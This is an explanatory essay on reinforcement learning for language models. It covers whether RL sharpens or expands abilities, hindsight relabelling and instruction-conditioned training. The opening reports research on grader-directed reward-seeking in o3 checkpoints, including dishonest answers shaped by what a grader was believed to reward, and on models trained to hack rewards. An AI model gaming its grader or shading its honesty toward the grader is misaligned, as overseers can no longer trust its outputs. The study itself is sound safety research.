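Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. They took checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training and made two copies of each. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents saying that graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite, and the other copy on documents with these preferences swapped. They then compared how often the two copies used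 the style. If the first used it in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour.

The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and company leadership, stayed near zero, so the model was not just becoming more obedient in general. Late in training, its honesty also depended much more on what it believed graders rewarded. In one case, a late checkpoint answered 4 to a request for a random odd number that came with what looked like a stray note saying that a grader rewarded even ones.

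The researchers checked the method on a model that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained to hack rewards. The model's gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward-hacking model changed far less, which matched Redwood's judgement that it had learned reward hacking less deeply.

These results make it harder to treat reward-seeking as a remote possibility. They do not refute Turner's account of how training works, because reasoning about the grader may have started as a behaviour that happened to accompany success and that reward then strengthened. The measurement cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim, and the upward trend comes from a single training run.

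## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

Reward strengthens behaviour that a model already produces, even if only occasionally. Researchers disagree about whether enough strengthening can give a model new abilities. Some argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, an effect called sharpening. Others argue that it can also expand the set of problems the model can solve. Most of the evidence comes from comparing a model's results before and after training, both with one attempt at each problem and with many.

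### How pass@k curves cross

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@1 is average accuracy.

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 10 per cent of its attempts. After training, it solves six of them in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the other four.

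| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.60 |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model is more than five times as accurate as the base model. But the base model overtakes it at the ninth attempt, because extra attempts help only with problems that a model sometimes solves.

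A crossing like this shows that training made some problems harder for the model, but not how much harder. If the trained model solved each of the last four problems once in a thousand attempts instead of never, its pass@64 would be 0.62, barely above 0.60. Its pass@1024 would be 0.86.

An evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. If c of n attempts succeed, the usual estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success:

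1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With one success in ten attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 0.5. When k equals n, any problem with even one success counts as fully solved, so single lucky attempts have the most influence at the right-hand end of the curve, where the argument about expansion takes place.

### Base models given hundreds of attempts

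*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison across several kinds of task. It compares each trained model with the model it started from, and most of the trained models had been released by other groups.

| Task | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME24, AMC23 |
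| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

On the mathematics tests, k went up to 128 for GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and up to 1,024 for AIME24 and AMC23. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models generally caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. Two models known for strong results on AIME24 started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but eventually fell behind.

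The trained models also solved few problems that their base models had not. On AIME24, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

In another experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 hard mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others of the same kind. In the first 150 steps of GRPO, pass@1 on the test problems rose from 10.2 to 25.1 per cent, while pass@256 fell slightly, from 69.1 to 68.3. By step 450, pass@1 had risen only to 28.3 and pass@256 had fallen to 63.9. Each step used 128 problems, so the run went through the training set about 29 times, and this repetition may have caused some of the later fall in pass@256.

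Their results include exceptions to the general pattern that base models score higher at large k. They also trained the same model with five other algorithms, and on MATH500 all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256, with 96.4 to 97.4 per cent against 96.2. The difference is only one to six problems, and the base model's high score left little room for improvement.

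Entropy collapse explains only part of the narrowing. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Training with 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 also helped a little, but did not close the gap.

### Lucky guesses and remembered answers

A model that makes 1,024 attempts at a problem with a whole-number answer might guess the answer by chance. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the solutions to problems that a model got right in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. The base model had 25 such problems on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and wrote at least one valid solution to 24 of them. The trained model also had 25 and wrote at least one valid solution to 23.

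For AIME24, the researchers removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any working, which left 18 of the 30. The base model solved seven of these only rarely, and five of the six clear cases had a valid solution. The trained model solved six only rarely, and four of those had a valid solution. Guessing therefore explains little of the base models' lead on these benchmarks, and even less of their lead in programming, where a response has to pass a set of tests.

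It is sometimes hard to decide whether a solution's reasoning is valid. Yue and colleagues print two solutions from the base model as examples of correct reasoning. One of them, about the possessions of 900 residents, reaches the right answer of 73 after two mistakes that cancel. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later calculates 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The method is sound, so a reader could reasonably accept the solution, but the model found the answer partly by luck or perhaps by memory.

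Memorization may explain part of these results, because Qwen models seem to have been trained on some of the test problems. As described earlier, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems word for word from their openings. A memorized answer that appears once in a hundred attempts would raise the base model's pass@k without showing that the model can solve the problem. Memorization is less likely to explain the programming results, which show the same crossing, because the LiveCodeBench problems date from August 2024 to January 2025.

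### Distillation from a stronger model

Yue and colleagues also tested a distilled model, meaning one fine-tuned on text that a stronger model wrote. DeepSeek had trained it from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long reasoning traces from its much larger model DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k they tested, whereas reinforcement learning on the same base model had improved pass@k only for small numbers of attempts.

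The difference makes sense because a teacher can supply solutions that the student would never have written, while on-policy training uses only the student's own. It also shows that the pass@k test can detect expansion. However, the two methods received different amounts and kinds of data. The comparison shows that a 7-billion-parameter network can hold more mathematical skill than this reinforcement learning gave it, but not whether a longer or better run could have reached the same level.

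### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model's accuracy can also rise because it learns to answer sooner. Evaluators limit response length, and an attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer scores 0. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separated this effect from the rest of the gain in twenty released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models these were trained from could already write long reasoning traces, a case that Yue and colleagues had mostly left open. Yang sampled eight attempts at each physics or mathematics problem and split the change in pass@1 into three parts.

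The gain in score from training can be split into two parts, finishing and reliability. Finishing is the change in the share of attempts that end within the limit, multiplied by the trained model's accuracy on finished attempts. Reliability is the change in accuracy on finished attempts, multiplied by the share that the base model finishes. Suppose a base model finishes 60 per cent of its attempts and gets half of those right, for a score of 0.30. After training, it finishes 90 per cent and gets 60 per cent of those right, for a score of 0.54. Finishing contributes 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 of the gain, and reliability contributes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The parts would be 0.15 and 0.09 if finishing were weighted by the base model's accuracy and reliability by the share that the trained model finishes.

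Reach covers problems that the base model seems unable to solve, so the first two parts exclude them. A problem qualifies if the base model finishes all eight attempts and gets every one wrong. Reach is the difference between the trained model's total score on these problems and the base model's total score on problems that the trained model failed in the same way, divided by the number of problems in the test. The subtraction corrects for bad luck. A model that solves a problem in 5 per cent of attempts will miss it eight times in a row 66 per cent of the time, so two identical models would each appear to solve some problems that the other could not. The subtraction also means that real new abilities and real losses can cancel out.

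At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in finishing within the limit made up 82 per cent of the combined size of the changes in finishing and reliability. Much of the trained models' advantage disappeared when the base models had more tokens. On problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 0.68 and the base models 0.44. With about 64,000 tokens, the base models scored 0.80. On problems chosen at the 8,000-token limit, more tokens raised the base models' score from 0.38 to 0.59, still below the trained models' 0.65.

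Sixteen of the twenty models were trained with a limit long enough for the base model to finish at least 93 per cent of its attempts. Reliability on physics rose in all sixteen, adding 3.2 points on average, while finishing more attempts added 0.2. Reach added at most 2.1 points for any model on any of four test sets.

Yang then examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and found just five that involved physics the base model had consistently got wrong. In one group of 121 cases, the base model solved 87 when given 56 more attempts. In other cases, the difference disappeared when both models tried again, or the base model had given the same answer in a different form.

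To find out what the more reliable models did differently, Yang had a language model read and compare right and wrong solutions to 40 problems that the base model sometimes solved. In 12 cases, the solutions differed only in the form of the answer or in how the checker graded it. In the rest, this reader identified 26 decisive steps, and a second reader found all of them in the base model's other attempts. For 17 of the 26, even the base model's wrong attempts stated the right step but didn't carry it through.

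These results are good evidence that most of the gain was in reliability or in finishing attempts. The evidence that training did not expand the models' reach depends more on how reach is defined. Between a tenth and a third of the gain came from problems that the base model never got right but on which it left some attempts unfinished. Yang counts this as changed behaviour, not new knowledge. That may be too strict, since the base models solved fewer than half of these problems even with 64,000 tokens. Language models also did most of the reading, and a person checked only a sample from one of the comparisons.

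### Newly solved problems and internal features

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for changes inside the model in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity with a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. They trained a single autoencoder on the base model and all its later checkpoints so they could follow the same feature throughout training.

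In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the features that grew most were associated with arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas. Adding these features to the base model's activity raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for the trained model. When the researchers ignored the format, the same intervention raised accuracy only from 27.5 to 33.3 per cent, and the trained model scored 30.8 per cent. Most of the early gain therefore came from putting answers in a format the checker could read.

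Du and colleagues also took 29 GSM8K problems that a mathematical version of the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and gave the base model 64 attempts at each. It solved all 29 at least once, with a pass@1 of 0.235 and a pass@8 of 0.78.

The base model already solved these problems in almost one attempt in four, so they were never close to the limit of what it could do. They counted as unsolved only because it failed them in a single test in which it always picked the most likely next token. The result illustrates well what an ordinary gain consists of, but it is weak evidence about problems that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts.

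Worked examples in the prompt raised the base model's accuracy nearly as much as reinforcement learning did on the school problems in GSM8K, but little more than a third as much on the competition problems in MATH-500. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 39.6 to 74.8 per cent with examples and to 76.0 per cent after reinforcement learning without them. On MATH-500, it rose from 36.0 to 45.2 per cent with examples and to 61.4 per cent after training.

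The book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) draws a firmer conclusion from a smaller test than the test can support. Verma compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained for 200 steps. Over 30 problems, training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, or from 20 problems solved to 19. A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts has a 53 per cent chance of missing it in all 64, so two tests of the same model might differ by one problem. Verma acknowledges the small sample but still calls the result decisive for this set-up, and cancelled a longer training run because of it.

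### Prolonged training

The longer run might have mattered, because one of the main arguments for expansion is that most experiments stop too soon. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged reinforcement learning enlarges the set of problems a model can solve. According to Verma, their recipe uses more steps, a wide range of tasks and periodic resets of the reference model. Verma says the 30-problem test did not cover this recipe.

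The reference model is the earlier version that a KL penalty keeps the policy close to. Resetting it means replacing it with a recent version of the policy, which can let training move the policy further from the original model than a single stage with the same penalty could. In the earlier example, the base model used a method once in 100,000 attempts, and the penalty kept that rate from rising above about 0.15 per cent because the best policy could multiply the odds of success by only about 148. If that policy becomes the new reference, the same penalty allows a rate of about 18 per cent, and after another reset it allows 97 per cent. These figures assume that each stage of training reaches its best policy, which would take a great many attempts when successes are so rare.

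Yang tested a later version, ProRL v2, which had trained for 3,000 steps on data that included science and engineering. At its training limit of about 8,000 tokens, its whole gain on physics came from finishing more of its answers. ProRL v2 also accounted for two of the five physics wins that held up in the close reading. Its reach would be 6.7 points if problems that the base model sometimes left unfinished counted as unsolved. No other model that Yang checked this way exceeded 2 points. Across sixteen models, the number of training steps hardly predicted how many problems a model solved consistently that its base model had failed in all eight attempts.

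These findings weaken the claim that longer training is enough to give a model new abilities, but they do not cover the full variety of tasks used in ProRL's training. A skill that is common in pretraining text, such as school physics, may be a poor test of whether reinforcement learning adds abilities, because the base model was already trained on so much of it.

Du and colleagues found that longer training modestly improved their own model. They restarted a run that seemed to have levelled off and continued it for 2,000 steps without lowering the learning rate. Accuracy ignoring format rose from 30.0 per cent in the base model to 40.8 per cent. The model had mostly learned the format within the first 50 steps of the original run, while its reasoning improved more slowly. Researchers who stop an experiment early could therefore see sharpening or formatting and miss a later change. However,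 the gain was in single-attempt accuracy, and the base model might have solved the same problems with more attempts.

### Combining known skills

A model could also gain a new ability by learning to combine skills it already has. In the invented algebraic systems described in the first section, training on single operations raised success on problems that required several operations. Success on those problems rose roughly in line with the product of the success rates on the individual steps.

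Suppose a problem needs ten independent steps, and training raises the success rate for each from 0.3 to 0.7. The chance of solving the whole problem then rises from about 0.000006 to 0.028. The base model would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model would have a 97 per cent chance in 128. On a pass@k test, training would appear to have expanded the set of solvable problems, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time and training had only made each one more reliable.

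Sharpening can therefore lead to expansion, because a model that becomes reliable at the parts of a problem can become able to solve the whole. However, the experiment tested problems of at most five operations, and real problems are less tidy. Choosing among several theorems, or noticing that an earlier result applies, takes more than a high success rate on each separate step.

Transfer from one problem to another also seems limited when training is brief. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model repeatedly on 60 hard physics problems and raised its success rate on them from 10 to 28 per cent, but its success rate on 293 other hard problems did not change. Hints about how to set up a problem raised the share of training responses that stated the right set-up from 55 to 92 per cent, but Yang could not show that training with hints helped more on new problems than ordinary training did. These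 runs had at most 60 updates, so they do not rule out transfer on a larger scale.

### Success after a long flat period

Researchers who think reinforcement learning adds abilities also cite runs in which a model makes no visible progress for a long time and then learns quickly. The model described earlier, which learned a film quotation from sparse reward, followed this pattern from a starting success rate of 3.5 per cent.

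A policy's success rate can rise suddenly without a sudden discovery. When a policy with one logit for success and one for failure is trained with exact gradients, its success rate p grows at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². Growth is slow at first because a rare action is seldom sampled and each small increase makes it only slightly less rare. If p starts at 0.001, it stays below 0.01 for 89 per cent of the time it takes to reach 0.5. After four-fifths of that time, the policy still succeeds only about once in 190 attempts. A developer watching the average success rate would probably have stopped the run by then.

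Both sides can cite this pattern as evidence. The model did produce the behaviour before training, so a large enough k would have revealed it. But a test with eight attempts would have missed it about 75 per cent of the time, and after training the model performed it reliably. The models that never produced the quotation before training did not learn it.

### Objectives that preserve rare solutions

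The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found might be specific to GRPO and similar algorithms. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* provides some support for this. Its method, MaxRL, gives more weight to problems that a model rarely solves, and it beat both the base model and GRPO over many attempts in seven of eight comparisons.

The paper also reports that, given a perfect checker, a MaxRL model can use repeated attempts up to 20 times as efficiently as a GRPO model. Because this comparison is with GRPO and not the base model, MaxRL could be losing fewer of the base model's solutions rather than finding new ones. The evidence for expansion on particular problems comes from three AIME problems, too few to tell how often it happens.

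MaxRL still needs a first success to learn from a problem. The paper proves that the gradient of its full objective is the average gradient over only the successful attempts. However, what the model learns from one problem may help it solve another.

### Game players that learned from scratch

Reinforcement learning can produce abilities that an agent did not have at the start. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games and reached superhuman strength, and DeepMind's Atari agents also began with untrained networks. Yue and colleagues accept these cases but argue that language models differ because they have vastly more possible actions and rely on pretraining to find a sensible response at all. Responses far from what pretraining taught are usually nonsense and earn no reward, so training has little chance to reinforce an unfamiliar idea.

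Go also differs from most mathematics problems because an agent can learn it by playing against itself. One side wins every game, so even a random player gets examples of success from the beginning, and the opponent improves as the agent does. A language model trained on a fixed list of problems gets no reward from those that are too hard and learns nothing more from those it has mastered. Without regular rewards, even the strong Atari agent described earlier scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

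The game-playing agents are therefore strong evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning can only make existing abilities more reliable. They are weaker evidence about what happens when a language model trains on a few thousand mathematics problems. They make it more plausible that language models could gain new abilities from tasks that get harder as they improve, or from tools and environments that supply information the models lack. Yue and colleagues suggest better exploration and interaction over many turns as ways past the limits they found.

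### What counts as new

The two sides often define a new ability differently. It might mean solving a problem that the base model could not solve, writing a step that it would not write, or just performing an action that it could not perform reliably. Solving the ten-step problem would be a new ability by the first and third definitions but not by the second.

Yue and colleagues tested directly whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They measured each solution's perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so it is lower when the model assigns the text higher probability. The trained model's solutions had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own solutions. The test covered only two AIME24 problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

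An average over tokens can also obscure one unlikely step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution is ordinary except for one choice that the base model would make once in 100,000 times. That choice raises the solution's perplexity by only about 1.2 per cent, yet the base model would almost never produce a solution that depends on it. Low perplexity is good evidence that the trained model writes in a familiar way, but it can't show that the base model would have found the important step.

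Verma measured how much training changed the log probability of each of 2,048 tokens of mathematical text. The half of the tokens where the base model was least certain accounted for 99.8 per cent of the total change, and 5 per cent of the tokens accounted for half of it. This fits the idea that training mostly settles choices the model was already undecided about. But the base model wrote all the text, so the test could not reveal passages that only the trained model would write.

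Du and colleagues found a case that neither side's definition fits well. They identified a group of features that the model needed for arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model cut its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8 to 24.2 per cent. The base model had these features too, but their activity faded as it wrote, while the trained model kept them active. Forcing them on in the base model recovered only 6 of the about 34 points gained through training. The trained model had therefore learned to use existing features in a way that switching them on did not reproduce.

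### How large k may be

Given enough attempts, a base model that samples every token with some positive probability will write any given solution. If that counted as having an ability, training could never add one to a language model. AlphaGo Zero would not have gained any abilities either, since a random player has a tiny chance of playing any legal game. Yue and colleagues recognise this problem and stress that their base models succeeded within realistic numbers of attempts.

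A realistic value of k depends on the purpose. For a developer planning reinforcement learning, a sensible k is the number of attempts the training run can make at each task. For a person using the model, it might be three or four. Any claim about whether training added an ability therefore needs to state k.

A large k also makes both claims harder to establish. An evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts to be 95 per cent sure of seeing at least one success from a model with a success rate of 0.001. If neither model solves a problem in 64 attempts, training might still have raised the success rate on it a hundredfold, from 0.00001 to 0.001.

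### Small models and frontier training

Most of these experiments used fairly short training runs on open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. The largest AI companies can train larger models for longer and on more varied tasks, so these results may not apply to their models.

Studies of small models might underestimate how much reinforcement learning expands abilities. In Yang's study, four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters had higher reach on physics than any smaller model. Some of this difference was an artefact of the checker, which more often rejected the larger models' answers over their form. A more lenient judge removed most of the 32-billion-parameter model's reach. Yang leaves open whether real reach grows with size.

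A larger base model could also leave less for reinforcement learning to add, since it has learned more from pretraining and may already solve the problems occasionally. The gains from reinforcement learning would then look even more like sharpening existing abilities. Outsiders would also find it harder to compare the trained model with its base model, because companies often release only the trained one.

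Agents with tools also differ because a model that can run a program gets the program's real output, so its next step depends on information that its weights could not supply. Extra attempts at a closed mathematics problem don't provide such information. The mathematics studies therefore give little guidance about whether long training in a rich environment would lead a model to methods that its base model would not have tried in any practical number of attempts.

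### One success in a thousand, before and after training

Suppose a base model proves a type of theorem in one attempt out of a thousand, and training raises its success rate to 95 per cent. If each attempt takes little computing and a program can check the proofs, a user could already get a correct proof from the base model after about a thousand attempts on average. In that case, training has saved a great deal of computing but made no new proofs possible.

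The base model is close to useless to a user without a reliable checker. Its one valid proof may look no more convincing than the 999 others, and the most common conclusion would probably be wrong. In tasks that change the world, such as sending a payment, even a perfect checker would not help much, because the user cannot undo failed attempts. For these users, the trained model can do something the base model could not, regardless of the pass@k curves.

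The evidence so far supports the sharpening view for typical short training runs of small and medium-sized language models on mathematics, programming and physics. Their base models could already solve most of the newly solved problems when given more attempts or more room to write. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that reinforcement learning cannot add abilities. Game-playing agents are counterexamples, and the tests on language models are too small to establish it. Even when reinforcement learning only turns a rare success into a dependable one, it expands what the model can do on request.

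## How a behaviour becomes tied to a request

Users can decide when a model solves equations only if it is likely to solve them when asked and unlikely to otherwise. Training that makes the model reliable at solving equations does not by itself ensure this.

A policy with just two adjustable numbers shows how reward can make an action reliable without making it selective. Let u be the policy's general tendency to solve equations, and let v be an extra tendency that applies only when the prompt asks for a solution. The probability of solving is

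1 / (1 + exp(−(u + v))) on request, and 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) otherwise.

If u and v both start at 0, the policy solves half of all equations, whatever the prompt. Suppose the developer trains it only on prompts that ask for a solution. Each update then raises u and v by the same amount, because they contribute equally to the action. When their sum reaches 3, the policy solves 95 per cent of equations on request, but it also solves 82 per cent of those the user only wanted copied. If the developer adds prompts that ask for a copy and rewards copying, u falls. With u = −3 and v = 6, the policy solves 95 per cent on request and 5 per cent otherwise.

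A pretrained model can already tell many requests apart, so the spillover would usually be smaller than this. But the spread of OpenAI's goblins beyond the "Nerdy" prompt suggests it can be large.

### Putting a behaviour on cue

Animal trainers have long dealt with the same problem. To teach a dog to spin on command, a trainer can wait until the dog spins on its own and reward it each time, a method called capturing. The dog then spins more often, but at any time. Next, the trainer starts to give a signal, such as a circling finger, and rewards only the spins that follow it. The dog gets no reward for spinning without the signal, so it does this less often. Psychologists call the result stimulus control, meaning that how often the behaviour occurs depends on whether the signal is present.

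The dog may still have learned to spin at any hand movement. To correct this, the trainer introduces other gestures and rewards other actions after them, so that a spin after a raised palm brings no reward. The original signal works because reward has followed spinning only when that signal was present, not because it triggers a reflex, as pepper triggers a sneeze.

A trainer can teach a dozen such pairings one at a time. People make far too many different requests of a language model to train each pairing separately, so developers need a method that trains many at once and extends to new ones.

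### Goal-conditioned learning

In goal-conditioned learning, the policy receives a goal g along with the state, so its action probabilities become π(a|s, g). The reward r(s, a, g) also depends on the goal. The developer draws a starting state and a goal, usually at random. After the agent acts, a program checks whether the outcome satisfies the goal, and training adjusts a single network used for every goal.

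The same outcome can earn full reward under one goal and nothing under another. A robot arm that always pushes a box into the same corner succeeds only when that corner is the goal, so the best policy has to use g. Because the goal is an input, the network may also respond sensibly to goals it has never received. An arm that has learned to push a box 30 and 32 centimetres can probably push it 31. The signals used to train a dog do not allow this, because a signal such as a circling finger does not describe the spin it is paired with.

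The difficulty is getting started, because an untrained arm almost never pushes the box to a spot chosen at random.

### Treating an accident as the goal

In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to learn from these failures. When an agent aims for one outcome and produces another, its actions still show how to produce the second. Their method stores each episode with its original goal, then stores it again with a goal the agent reached.

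"Hindsight Experience Replay" illustrates its method with a task in which the agent sees a row of bits and must turn it into a target row by flipping one bit at a time. Each step earns −1 unless it reaches the target, in which case it earns 0. Suppose the row starts as 0000 and the target is 1011. The agent flips the second bit, the fourth, the second again and then the first, which gives 0100, 0101, 0001 and finally 1001. Every step earns −1 because the row never matches the target. The method also stores a second copy of the attempt, with the target changed to 1001, the row the agent ended on. In that copy, the last flip earns 0. The agent now has an example of what to do when the row is 0001 and someone asks for 1001.

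The second copy is accurate because the goal affects only which actions the agent chooses. Flipping the first bit of 0001 gives 1001 whatever the goal. But the learning algorithm has to be off-policy, because the agent chose its flips while pursuing a different goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a deep Q-network, which estimates how much reward will follow each action for a given state and goal.

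These estimates also limit the credit given to wasted steps, such as flipping the second bit and then flipping it back on the recorded route to 1001. Ignoring a small discount for later rewards, that route scores −3, while flipping only the first and fourth bits would score −1. The network estimates the value of each flip from the best continuation it has learned, so it can come to rate the shorter route higher once it has been trained on other episodes that contain the missing steps.

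### Checking the bit-flipping results

Andrychowicz and colleagues reported that the network solved the task for rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it. They also said that standard methods are bound to fail above 40 bits because they will never reach a success. Simple arithmetic can check these figures. A row of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states, and each episode lasts n steps. The target is equally likely to be any of the 2ⁿ − 1 states other than the starting one, and an agent that ignores the target visits at most n of them. Its chance of success is therefore at most n/(2ⁿ − 1).

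Their training schedule has 200 epochs of 50 cycles, with 16 episodes in each cycle, or 160,000 episodes in all.

| Bits | Possible states | Highest chance of accidental success per episode | Expected successes in 160,000 episodes, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8,192 | 1 in 630 | 254 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 1 in 52,000 | 3 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 1 in 36 million | 0.004 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 1 in 27 billion | 0.000006 |
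| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | 1 in 23 trillion | 0.000000007 |

The claim about 40 bits holds by a wide margin. The training ran on eight parallel workers, and even if each completed the full schedule, the chance of a single success at 40 bits would be about 1 in 21,000. An exploration bonus would not help much, because no agent could search so many states.

The limit of 13 bits needs a different explanation. At 14 bits the agent could still expect up to 137 accidental successes, but these were probably too rare for this network and algorithm to learn from. A better-tuned learner might have managed a few more bits.

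With 50 bits, all eight workers together could visit at most 64 million states, fewer than one in 17 million of the possible states. Almost every test target would therefore be new, so the network must have learned the general rule of flipping the bits that differ from the target. That rule works for every goal, which makes the task unusually favourable to relabelling.

*Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) extended the idea to policy gradients, the family of algorithms that developers now use for language models. With 8 bits, an agent could reach the target by chance in up to 3.5 per cent of episodes, and ordinary policy gradients also learned the task well. One version with hindsight learned it more than 400 batches sooner but got worse with further training. With 16 bits, chance success fell to at most one episode in about 3,900, or one in every 240 batches of 16 episodes. Learning with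 hindsight was stable and efficient on this harder task.

### Robot arms and the choice of substitute goals

Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, to slide a puck to a spot beyond the arm's reach, and to pick up a box and hold it at a point in the air. In each task, the goal was a target position for the object. A standard off-policy algorithm learned none of these tasks by itself, and with an exploration bonus it made some progress only on sliding. With relabelling, it solved all three almost perfectly. On a real robot, the picking policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after they retrained it with noise in the position readings.

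The best substitute goals were positions the object reached later in the same episode, with four or eight for each step. With more than eight, performance fell because too little of the stored experience kept its original goal. Vazaios et al. (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, found a similar balance in an agent that plans by searching ahead, which struggled to learn with too few relabelled samples and became less stable with too many.

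Relabelling ties outcomes to requests very efficiently, but it can also only use outcomes the agent already produces by accident. If an arm never lifts the box, every substitute goal will be a position on the table. In the picking task, Andrychowicz and colleagues started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that this was unnecessary if some of the original goals were on the table.

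### Relabelling instructions

A program can read the position of a box and use it as the new goal. When the goal is a sentence, a person or a program has to write a description that fits what the agent did. *HIGhER* (2019) describes an agent in a simple simulated world that learns to write these descriptions from its own successful episodes. This removes the need for a human expert, but the agent needs some successes before it can describe its failures.

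More recent methods use pretrained models to write the descriptions. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model describes what a robot did in a video of its failed attempt. The description replaces the original instruction, and the training update corrects for the robot having followed a different one. *AgentHER* (2026) applies the idea to failed runs of language-model agents. It accepts a new goal only if the agent's observations support every factual claim in it and two separate language models assign high confidence that the run achieves it. Without these checks, a wrong description could train the agent to do one thing when a user asks for another.

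Language also makes it harder to teach an agent when not to take an action. A row of bits can match only one target, so an agent that learns to reach 1001 on request has also learned not to stop at 1011. But one piece of text can satisfy thousands of instructions, so rewarding a model for following an instruction to answer in lower case gives it no reason to use capitals at other times.

In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) treated the instruction as the goal and the language model as a goal-conditioned policy. The model first answers a set of questions. A program then checks each answer and rewrites the instruction to match, so that even a wrong answer becomes an example of following its instruction. The developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten instructions and their answers, then repeats the process.

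They added a term to the training objective that compares the probability of an output under its own instruction with its probability under others. For an output o, its own instruction p and one alternative p′, the term is

−ln [P(o|p) / (P(o|p) + P(o|p′))],

and training tries to make it small. If the output has probability 0.02 under both instructions, the term is 0.69. Doubling both probabilities leaves it at 0.69, because the model has become more likely to produce the output without becoming more selective. If the probabilities change to 0.04 and 0.01, the term falls to 0.22.

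On twelve reasoning tasks, the small model FLAN-T5-large averaged 27 per cent before training and 68 per cent afterwards. Fine-tuning only on the model's correct answers gave 56 per cent, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm gave 35. This shows that failures can be useful training data. The results are weaker evidence about control, because the tests measured only whether answers were correct and the researchers did not report results without the comparison term.

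### Replaying a response with a shorter instruction

In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a simpler way to rewrite instructions. Suppose a user asks for a product description of fewer than 100 words, in lower case, with two bullet points, the word "durable" and no commas. The model meets every requirement except the last. Their method gives this response a reward of 0 under the original instruction. It also stores a copy of the response with the comma rule removed from the instruction, and gives that copy a reward of 1. The two copies have the same text, so the difference in reward can only teach the model about the comma rule.

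Partial credit is less specific. A response that contains a comma and one that is too long would both score 0.8, so the score would not show which rule was broken.

The researchers sampled six responses to each instruction and replayed two of the failures. Early in training they preferred responses with high entropy, and later those that met more of the requirements. They compared the method with reinforcement learning that gave either no credit or partial credit to incomplete responses. One of their tests was IFEval, which contains instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count.

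| Model and test | Before training | All-or-nothing reward | Partial credit | Replay with rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
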